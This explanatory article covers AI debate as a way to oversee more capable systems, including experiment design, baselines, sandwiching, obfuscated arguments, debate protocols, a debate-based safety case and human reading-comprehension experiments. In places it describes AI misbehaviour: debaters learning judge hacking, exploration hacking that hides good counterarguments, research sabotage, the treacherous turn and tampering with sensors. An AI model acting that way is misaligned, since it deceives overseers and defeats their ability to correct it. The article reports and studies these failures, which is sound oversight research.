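# Test Tasks for AI Debate Experiments and What Their Results Show About Overseeing Smarter Systems

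## How a debate experiment works and why it needs stand-ins

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge less capable than either of them decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems that outperform people. Researchers consider it an approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways people can give accurate feedback to systems more capable than themselves.

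Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, training produces models that sound truthful but may not be. Debate is meant to address this by adding a second, equally capable system that is rewarded for exposing the first one's errors.

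### The proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent is trained to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, the user can take the opening answer without holding the debate.

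Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies against an able opponent will probably lose. Irving and colleagues hope that, as a result, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone). They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

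The main example is a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. An agent that changes its answer halfway, say to Hawaii, loses, because the switch concedes that its first answer was not the best. The judge sees only one line of argument, not all the considerations for and against each destination. But if both agents are strong, Bob's win is evidence about the lines they did not argue, much as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

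The mathematical argument comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone on a question q, H can settle the problems in the class P. If an agent may hand it a piece of evidence x, H only has to check that evidence, and the answer is yes when there is some x for which H(q, x) = 1. This gives the class NP. Now let an opponent reply with y. The condition becomes

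∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

so the first agent wins only with an x that survives every possible reply. Each further statement adds another alternation. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP and, most computer scientists believe, a great deal more.

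A debate about counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below roughly a million and how many fall in each half of that range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is false, at least one of the two counts is also false, and Bob says which. They repeat this on that half, and after about twenty halvings one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, because the theorem assumes agents with unlimited computing power and a judge who is limited but never makes a mistake.

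They also name conditions that an experiment must meet. The agents must be roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger Alice could lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. Any evidence the agents reveal must be genuine, since a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. The judge must also be good enough. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may lose track of a long exchange even when each step is simple. They say experiments are needed to find out whether human judges are good enough.

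### One experiment, step by step

Michael and colleagues ran debates between people under rules that illustrate every part of a debate experiment. The questions were about science-fiction short stories and came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters had access to the story, but the judge did not.

1. The experimenter picks a question and two candidate answers: the correct one, and the wrong one that earlier readers of the story most often marked as the best distractor.
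2. Each debater receives one of the answers at random and has to defend it.
3. The judge reads the question and writes down a probability for each answer before hearing any argument.
4. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be verified quotes, passages that the software has confirmed to be in the story and highlights for the judge.
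5. The judge comments, asks questions and revises the probabilities, then either stops or buys another round at a small cost in points. In later rounds the debaters take turns, but the judge sees their new speeches only when both are ready. The debater with the false answer often takes longer to write, and the delay would give the game away.
6. When the judge stops, the latest probabilities stand as the verdict, and the experimenter compares them with the answer key.

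That answer key is the experiment's ground truth, the record of which answer is right against which the experimenter scores the judge. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge favours the correct answer; with two options, guessing gives 50%. Michael and colleagues also gave each judge a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with an even split scores −1. One who continues twice and ends at 80% for the correct answer scores about −0.42, and one who ends at 80% for the wrong answer scores about −2.42. The logarithm makes honesty the best policy for the judge: someone who really is 70% sure gets the highest expected score by reporting 70%. The charge for extra rounds has a different purpose. Without it the debaters could go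 on quoting until the judge had read the entire story, and there would be nothing left to test. Each debater scores log₂ of the probability that the judge gives to that debater's answer, with no charge for length.

Experiments with language models follow the same outline, but with stricter rules. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debate lasts three rounds. Both models write at the same time in each round, and each argument is limited to 150 words. The judge, a person or another model, reads the finished transcript of at most 900 words and picks an answer. Model judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position, so they get every transcript twice, with the order of the debaters swapped. In other experiments, the debaters take turns, so the second can respond to the first within the same round.

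Nearly all these experiments assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie, which departs from the proposal. Irving and colleagues wanted agents to choose their own answers, so that nobody would have to argue for a falsehood. For experiments, though, they recommended fixing the roles in advance, partly because human debaters might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. They reasoned that if the honest side wins against any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would end up honest. This condition is demanding with real debaters, because an experiment includes only the liars that the experimenter managed to find or build.

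Assigning sides can also let the answer key influence the result. Khan and colleagues advise against telling the model on the wrong side that its answer is false and that it should deceive, because models trained to be honest then tend to concede. If the wrong side concedes every time, the judge is always right, but the protocol would not work without an answer key to tell the debaters who is lying. Feedback to judges can depend on the answer key too. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after every debate to help them improve, and noted that such feedback might not be available in actual use.

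### What the experimenter compares debate with

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little unless we know how accurate the same judge would be without the debate. The simplest comparison is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the two answers and decides alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call this direct question-answering in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and Khan and colleagues call the judge "naive". If the judge's handicap is a missing text, the experimenter can also measure the accuracy of an informed judge, who has the text, to get a rough upper limit on accuracy after a debate.

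Comparing debate with direct answering cannot show whether the second debater helped, since one adviser might have helped just as much. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one of the two answers and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. The consultant argues for the right answer half of the time, and gets twice a debater's length allowance to keep the amount of text equal. Khan and colleagues run every question once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and average the two accuracies.

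Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a single expert advises a person who cannot check the expert's claims and is dishonest in half the cases. An actual model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half of the time, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that assigning the consultant's answer at random makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. They also test open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. This is closer to how people use an AI adviser, and it shows what happens when the adviser is sincerely wrong.

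### Why the gap has to be artificial

The scoring step needs an answer key, but debate is meant for situations where none exists, because the systems know more than any human expert and nobody can say independently which of them is right. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes the problem as measuring improvement on questions where we do not know what an improvement would be. A second obstacle in 2018 was that existing systems were weaker than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues avoided both problems by substituting an advantage in knowledge for an advantage in reasoning. They gave the debaters information that the judge could not see, which in their own small demonstration was an image.

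Experimenters since then have either handicapped a capable judge or picked a weaker one. Khan and colleagues describe three arrangements, with examples from the models of their time.

- **Information-asymmetric:** the debaters have material that the judge lacks. All three parties are copies of GPT-4-Turbo, but only the debaters can read the story that the question is about.
- **Capability-asymmetric:** everyone sees the same material, and the debaters are better at the task. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argue before the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo.
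- **Symmetric:** debaters and judge are equal in both respects. GPT-4-Turbo judges a debate between two copies of itself, with nothing hidden.

The natural baseline for debate depends on the arrangement. Khan and colleagues compare debate with consultancy when the text is hidden from the judge. For the other two arrangements, they use the judge model's accuracy when it answers alone, after seeing a few worked examples or reasoning step by step. A symmetric experiment can show whether a model improves its own answers by arguing with itself, but it provides little evidence about oversight because it has no weaker party. Questions that require specialist training add a complication because the judge may lack both knowledge and skill. A lay judge may see the whole question and still not know what the words mean.

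Recent designs combine or vary these elements. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses human judges without expertise in the subject, chooses its models by their benchmark scores, and measures each judge's accuracy on the relevant sub-topics before the debate begins. Measuring accuracy beforehand is a useful safeguard because a model with lower overall scores may still be competent on the questions being debated. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem and an answer proposed by a stronger model, and in the debate condition also reads a critic's case. The judge then decides whether the answer deserves a reward, which is closer to what a judge would do in training.

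External validity is the extent to which an experiment's result holds in the situation the experiment stands for. A sound experiment may establish that debate helped these judges with these stories and still leave open whether it would help anyone supervise a system that reasons better than any human. Khan and colleagues say that their strong and weak parties differ only in access to information, whereas future systems may differ in reasoning or in some other skill. Kenton and colleagues make the same criticism of tasks that hide a text from the judge, calling the judge's limitation artificial.

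Choosing a weaker model as judge removes that objection but raises others. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which has a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one, warns that the two models have similar architectures and training data, and that the gap between people and superhuman systems may produce different kinds of failure. Also, a judge who has not read the story could probably answer the question after reading it, whereas a person judging a superhuman system might have every relevant page and still be unable to follow the argument. Kenton and colleagues identify this as a key uncertainty about the whole approach.

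## Deciding which claim the experiment is meant to support

People who say that debate works may mean that judges learn something from the transcript, that debate beats the alternatives, that judges become more accurate as debaters get stronger, or that training on judges' verdicts produces honest systems. These claims need different experiments. Supervising superhuman systems depends mainly on the last claim, which is the hardest to test.

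### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

The weakest claim is that the transcript gives the judge useful information, and a before-and-after test is enough to check it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate about them, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The judges learned something, but their final accuracy was too close to the 50% expected from guessing for anyone to rely on their verdicts safely.

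A stronger claim is that debate beats both direct answering, where judges work alone, and help from a single consultant. Testing it takes three conditions, with the same questions, comparable judges and similar amounts of text. If judges score 60% alone, 75% after a debate and 75% with a consultant, then help was useful but the second debater added nothing. If they score 85% alone, 80% after a debate and 65% with a consultant, then debate beats consultancy but judges do better with no help, so an experimenter who left out direct answering would mistake the result for a success.

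Neither comparison shows what would happen with stronger debaters. To claim that accuracy rises with debater strength, the experimenter needs debaters of several strengths to argue the same questions before the same judge. Strength must be measured separately, for example by how often a debater wins, so that "stronger" doesn't just mean "more truthful". In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael treats a rising curve of accuracy against strength as evidence that developers can keep optimising the debaters. Khan and colleagues found such a curve for debate and a falling one for consultancy. Michael warns, though, that their model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so the contrast may be partly due to an unusually gullible judge. A curve also covers only the strengths tested, so it wouldn't reveal a dishonest tactic that becomes possible only above that range.

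To test the claim that training on verdicts yields honest systems, an experimenter must train the debaters only on the judge's verdicts, then use a withheld answer key to check whether the trained model's own answers have improved. Michael considers this the main gap in the evidence he reviews, which shows that supervisors become more accurate but not that models do. He also points out that a trainer will often have to choose between two wrong answers, and that researchers have hardly studied how to make that choice so that it improves the model. Later training experiments have raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned judge hacking, or winning by exploiting the judge's errors.

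A judge's average accuracy does not reliably predict how training will turn out. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. Training with a judge who is right 70% of the time still rewards honesty on average if the mistakes are random, but if the judge is right 95% of the time and one kind of argument always fools it, debaters will learn to use that argument. An experiment on the training claim should therefore report both the number and kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

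Even a truthful system might not do what people want. Michael rejects the argument that we could solve alignment by asking a truthful system what the right thing to do is. The overseer sees only the user's instruction, which may differ from what the user had in mind, and users are often mistaken about what they want. Debating whether an answer is correct would not solve either problem.

### Sandwiching as an inference

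Sandwiching is a way to get evidence about superhuman systems from experiments that still have an answer key. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes choosing a model that is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group supervises the model, and the researcher looks for methods that let this group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For example, people who can't code might train a coding model, while software engineers provide the standard for comparison. People who know English but almost no French might train a translation model to the standard that bilingual people would reach. Bowman and colleagues ran an experiment based on this idea in 2022.

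An experiment can establish only that non-experts using debate reach the level of experts. The claim that experts using debate should then exceed their own level is an inference from that result. Michael argues in his talk that if optimising a model under a non-expert's supervision brings the pair up to expert performance, this is evidence that an expert using the same protocol could get reliable superhuman performance. He adds that repeatable tests of this kind are hard to devise, which is why researchers so often use stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Someone who has read the story plays the expert, and someone who hasn't plays the non-expert.

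Cotra describes two conditions under which the second step would be reasonable, although she says she is very unsure what work beyond sandwiching would look like. The researchers must not have built the experts' knowledge into the tools that help the non-experts, and similar tools must have worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability. If both hold, she sees no particular reason for the method to fail just as models go from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. This argument from continuity supports only a short step beyond the best humans. A single experiment with one kind of judge and one kind of question doesn't meet her conditions. A stronger design would test judges at three or four levels of ability to see whether debate helps all of them.

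A commenter on Cotra's post argued that training must involve no experts and none of their data, and Cotra agreed. A debate experiment can easily break this requirement, because the answer key can influence the debaters' instructions or the judges' feedback. The same discussion includes an objection to sandwiching itself, based on the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. According to the objection, people have faced this problem for centuries, and an owner who also knew the law would still usually get a better contract. If so, sandwiching may fail even before the question of extrapolating from it arises.

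Another commenter pointed out that people broadly agree on what makes medical advice good, so experts can provide a standard, but people agree much less about some of the choices that powerful AI systems may face. Cotra accepts that her proposal doesn't directly address the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well while it knows it is in training and causes harm later. She hopes milder forms will appear first and that researchers can study them. A debate experiment with cooperative models would provide little evidence about this problem.

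The gap between laypeople and experts also differs from the gap between experts and a superhuman system in a way that no choice of subject removes. Laypeople can become experts, so at least some people have learned to understand everything that separates those two groups, but nobody has learned to understand what would separate experts from a superhuman system.

Cotra suggests some checks for cases where no human expert can supply the standard. Researchers could give the same assistance to laypeople and to experts and see whether both groups produce models that behave alike. They could also wait for outcomes, for example by comparing a stock-picking model trained on feedback from assisted analysts with one trained on actual price changes over a year. Neither check is conclusive, because the two groups might share a mistake, and Cotra expects measurements of outcomes to become unreliable once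 systems can tamper with the cameras and sensors people use.

### Features of a superhuman gap

Whether the second step holds for an experiment depends on how closely its artificial gap resembles a real superhuman gap. A real one would probably have most of the following features, and an experimenter can check a proposed task against them.

- The judge cannot inspect some of the evidence. Hiding a story reproduces this, but in an unusually mild form, because software can verify the quotes. A system reporting on its own experience of millions of examples would have nothing comparable to quote from.
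- The judge cannot follow some of the reasoning, even with all the material in view. Hard mathematics or code can reproduce this for a weaker model. A hidden story usually can't.
- The judge lacks some of the concepts. Questions in graduate-level science reproduce part of this, although textbooks exist to explain those concepts.
- The full argument is too long to check. Khan and colleagues' transcripts stop at 900 words, so an experiment of that kind leaves this feature out.
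- The debaters play to win. Honest models tend to concede, so a prompt alone may not produce a determined liar.
- There is no answer key. An experimenter needs one for scoring, but can keep it away from the judge, the debaters and the training process until the end.

Even a very large information gap may reproduce only the first of these features. The length of the argument needs separate discussion because it led to the best-known objection to debate.

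### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose a debater defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion follows only if every step is right, and exactly one is wrong. The judge has time to check 20 steps. If the opponent can point to the wrong step, the judge checks it and the first debater loses. If the opponent can't find it, the judge can only choose steps at random and has a 20/1,000, or 2%, chance of finding the error.

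Passing the check is therefore very weak evidence that an argument is sound, because a sound argument of the same length always passes and this unsound one passes 98% of the time. A judge who starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound should be about 50.5% confident after finding no error. The judge would need to check 500 steps to have a 50% chance of catching the liar.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated argument problem, in which both debaters know that a long argument's conclusion is wrong but neither knows where the flaw is. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge hears nearly the same exchange in both cases.

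Their example from formal logic shows how to construct such an argument without knowing where it fails. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts two things:

A, and A ⇒ F.

Together, A and A ⇒ F imply F, which is false. Exactly one of the two statements is false. If A is true, A ⇒ F is false, because it leads from a true statement to a false one. If A is false, A ⇒ F counts as true. The debater now supports A with a new uncertain statement B, by asserting B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, and supports A ⇒ F in the same way with another statement C. Exactly one of these four assertions is false. Each further round doubles the number of assertions, so ten rounds produce 1,024, of which only one is false.

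Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates between people about physics questions. They say they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. Judges could not just distrust long arguments, because the honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments they wrote out had around 30 parts each, with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single part. However, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their evidence shows that capable people can produce obfuscated arguments, but not how often those arguments would defeat a good opponent.

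Experts often know things for reasons they can't explain to a layperson. A physicist may see an answer quickly by using concepts that took years to learn. Without those concepts, the argument becomes much longer, and the physicist's intuition may not help to find an error in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the same point about AI systems, where a computation may be short in a form that the AI can judge but infeasibly long in a form that a person can judge.

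This considerably weakens the theoretical promise of debate. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can use only polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in the class MA, which have complete proofs of manageable length that a judge can check using random numbers. Arguments are also safe if their conclusions hold despite a few mistakes. If a conclusion could be false only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, checking 20 steps at random would expose a false conclusion about 88% of the time.

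### Theoretical replies and what they assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols for debaters with limited computing power. The protocols must let the honest debater win with little more effort than it takes to solve the problem, and must keep the number of human judgements fixed however large the problem becomes. If two models argue over a long contract, for instance, a person might need to read only a few sentences, and no more for a contract ten times as long. The results also cover human judgements that vary at random.

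The guarantee applies when the honest debater can carry out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge. That debater can then find any bad step in a dishonest opponent's argument by redoing the work. But many of the problems people wanted debate for don't meet this condition, because the computation would be too long even for the AI if every step had to be one a person could judge.

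The same researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to handle more of those problems. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability instead of having to name the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate seems wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the 1,000-step example, the estimator could give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps were independent, the probability that all of them are right would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator would have cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error, and a prover who doesn't know where the error is can't easily show that any one estimate is wrong.

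An honest prover with an equally fragile argument faces the same doubt. The protocol therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the answer to the main question. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) lists two further assumptions. A manageable number of decompositions must lead to statements that the final judge can verify, and the estimator must respond to the prover's strategy as well as possible. When Guan and Hou trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model under this protocol, the models did not settle into the honest play that the theory predicts. Because the models were so small and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, this result is more informative about the difficulty of training than about the protocol.

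Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep the stability requirement and strengthen the guarantee. In their protocol, the first debater, Alice, decomposes a claim, and the second, Bob, either challenges one subclaim or objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so at least one sixth of all the papers are ones that she has misreported. Bob picks at random from the two thirds, and his chance of picking a misreported one is at least

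(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one misreported paper could reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him object, and Alice loses. She also loses if her argument relies on 1,000 steps that must all be right.

When a debate goes through several levels, this method requires far less checking than a full search. With five levels of 99 subclaims each, a full search would cover about 9.5 billion final statements. Bob has at least a 1 in 4⁵ (1 in 1,024) chance of reaching an error in one attempt, so a few thousand repetitions will probably expose it. For prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for every question that meets the requirement, and each debater does best by being honest whatever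 the other does.

They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking questions and using the answers without knowing anything about how people reach them. Further progress would need assumptions about human judgement, and experiments would have to test whether those are true. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similar efficiency with one prover and no opponent. Results of that kind make it more important to compare debate with a single adviser, because they suggest that some problems may not need a second debater.

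### What a debate-based safety case leaves to experiment

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will be safe in the setting where it will be used. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

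Their argument has four parts. Training must bring the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy. At such an equilibrium, the system must give wrong answers in only a small share of cases. Continued training must keep that share small. And the agent must be unable to cause unacceptable harm through so few errors, which restricts the argument to what they call low-stakes settings. They do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

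Buhl and colleagues expect proofs to cover part of this, such as whether a protocol gives the same answers as a debate that explored every argument and counterargument. But they can only hypothesise that such an exhaustive debate would reach the truth, which depends on the people judging it or on models that imitate them. They suggest measuring judges' systematic errors through trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where an answer key exists. They admit that the results may not carry over to subjects without one and that nobody knows how small the errors would have to be. They also doubt that step-by-step argument can capture everything a good researcher knows, since someone may have sound judgement about which project to pursue and still be unable to defend it.

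Stability is another open assumption. Buhl and colleagues are not yet sure how to support it and leave that part of their evidence blank. If it fails, prover-estimator debate gives no answer, which is safe but not useful. An experimenter could estimate how often stability fails by breaking realistic research questions into subclaims and slightly changing the subclaims' probabilities to see whether the conclusions change.

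They call exploration hacking a major gap. A model might avoid trying a high-reward strategy because it doesn't want training to reinforce it. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument that it would rather people didn't know about. The debates would then look settled even though better arguments were available. One test they propose is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that it had not been exploration hacking. They do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

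*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, but the paper argues that writers on AI too often treat it as a way to justify a system that has already been built. By the industry standard, no single round of debate experiments could close these gaps for good, since the agent and its judges may change while the system is in use.

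Buhl and colleagues also want experiments to test whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice and whether training reliably reaches equilibrium. They note that most earlier experiments used QuALITY and simple protocols in which debaters hardly broke their claims into subclaims. In such an experiment, a judge can do well on every question without facing an argument too long for the honest debater to check.

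## Hiding the text from the judge: debates between people

Many experimenters who hide a text from the judge to create an information gap have used stories from QuALITY. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built this collection of questions to test how well language models understand long documents.

### The stories and their questions

QuALITY has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Three quarters of the texts come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of those are science-fiction stories. Writers read each text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Most of the writers had a degree or work experience in literature or teaching. They were told to write unambiguous questions that drew on several parts of the text.

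Other people then tested every question. Five read the question and its options, then had 45 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. Another three or five read the whole text without a time limit, answered the question, and said whether it had a single best answer. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if most of the untimed readers agreed on the answer and found the question clear. The HARD subset, about half the collection, contains the questions that most of the timed readers got wrong. Writers earned a bonus for each clear question that people could not answer by skimming.

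A new group of readers answered a sample of the questions with the text and no time limit. The majority answer of three people matched the answer key on 93.5% of the sample and on 89.1% of the HARD questions in it. The timed readers averaged 48.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The HARD label is a little unreliable. Timed readers improved from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned to search better, so whether a question counts as hard depends partly on when timed readers saw it. An answer can also be hard to find in 45 seconds even if it sits in one paragraph. Untimed readers thought that a HARD question needed a third or more of the text only 26.1% of the time. *L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of long-document tests that reuses 20 of the stories, reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions. A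 debater can win a question like that by quoting the right paragraph, so few of these questions need a long argument.

The collection suits debate experiments because several careful readers have checked the answer key, and the texts are too long to fit into a debate, so debaters have to select. Because the stories are fiction, judges can rarely work out the answer from general knowledge. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges started with a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Researchers can also reuse a judge, because each new story is unfamiliar, whereas someone who judges a long series of physics debates will gradually learn physics.

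### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, reduced debate to one statement from each side, with no replies. Freelance writers read a story from a draft of QuALITY and wrote a case of up to 500 characters for one of two answers, with one to three excerpts as evidence. They earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer, because a wrong answer is harder to defend.

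The judges were 194 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and could search the entire story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts that both writers had chosen, and some saw the excerpts and the written arguments. Three judges answered each question in each condition.

Parrish and colleagues split the questions into three groups by how they had picked the wrong answer. Across the groups, judges scored 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with the excerpts, and 67.7% to 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. In every group, judges who read the arguments scored 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points lower than judges who saw only the excerpts.

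It is easy to read too much into the paper's title, because the excerpts were also part of the debate, selected by two opposed writers. Judges who received both the arguments and the excerpts were 1.0 to 5.2 points more accurate than judges with the story alone. The written arguments added nothing for judges who already had both sides' evidence and could look things up. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the beginning or after finding them too misleading.

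Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues suspected that the missing rebuttals explained the poor result, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) they hired ten professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. They tried out 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, again with the story available. Each judge answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain. In the comparison condition, judges saw the excerpts without the arguments.

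Judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% after the counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% without any arguments. They abstained on the rest. The experimenters then changed the payments so that judges had to be at least 75% sure, rather than 60%, for answering to be worthwhile. Judges now abstained on about a fifth of the questions. They were right 64.7% of the time with arguments and 66.7% without, and wrong a little over 13% of the time either way. Neither the arguments nor the second round had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

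Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. When members of the team graded a sample, arguments of every type averaged more than 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the opposing argument. But the graders noticed that some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers were defensible, so neither side was making a false claim for the other to expose.

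### The experiment that hid everything except the quotes

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story at all. They used only HARD questions about the Gutenberg stories, and dropped any on which untimed readers had disagreed or had said that a sentence or two of context was enough to answer. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's competitive debate team, and most of the others were members of the research team. Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions, all judged by people. The debaters or consultants were people in some sessions and GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in others.

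| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

In debates between people, judges came fairly close to the accuracy expected of a fully informed judge, which Michael and colleagues estimate at about 92.5%. They based this estimate on the debaters, who had read the story and rated after each session whether the official answer was really correct. Judges saw 3.5% of the story on average in debates and 5.8% with consultants, so debate's advantage did not come from showing judges more of the text.

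One debate that the researchers chose as an illustration shows how an opponent can expose a genuine but misleading quote. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to a group of Cubans. The debater with the wrong answer said he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted Pashkov telling them that his side favoured any disturbance close to the United States. The quote was in the story, which is all that verification can establish, and the judge moved to 70% for that answer. The other debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car so that they will be blamed for his operation. The judge finished at 99% for the right answer, remarking that this evidence came later in the story and was uncontested. A judge who discussed the same question with a single human consultant did not find the right answer.

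The ten-point advantage over consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the true advantage could be close to zero or as large as 20 points. The comparison was also not fully randomised. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June, when their participants already had months of practice with debate, so part of the difference may be because judges were less used to questioning a consultant. The advantage is still barely significant after a statistical correction for which judges took part in which condition.

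The judges' scores look worse than their accuracy. Only debates between people produced an average score above −1, which a judge gets by stopping immediately with an even split between the answers. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of the shortfall in the other conditions. Overconfidence probably explains much of the rest, since logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Even in debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts would sometimes reward a false answer that the judge was nearly certain was true.

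### Did more skilled debaters help?

Michael and colleagues conclude that as debaters become more skilled, debate improves and consultancy gets worse. They base this on comparing GPT-4 with human debaters, not on following people as they improved. In debate, judges' accuracy was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with people. In consultancy, it was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with people. Each trend therefore has only two points, and the difference between GPT-4 and people is not statistically significant for either protocol.

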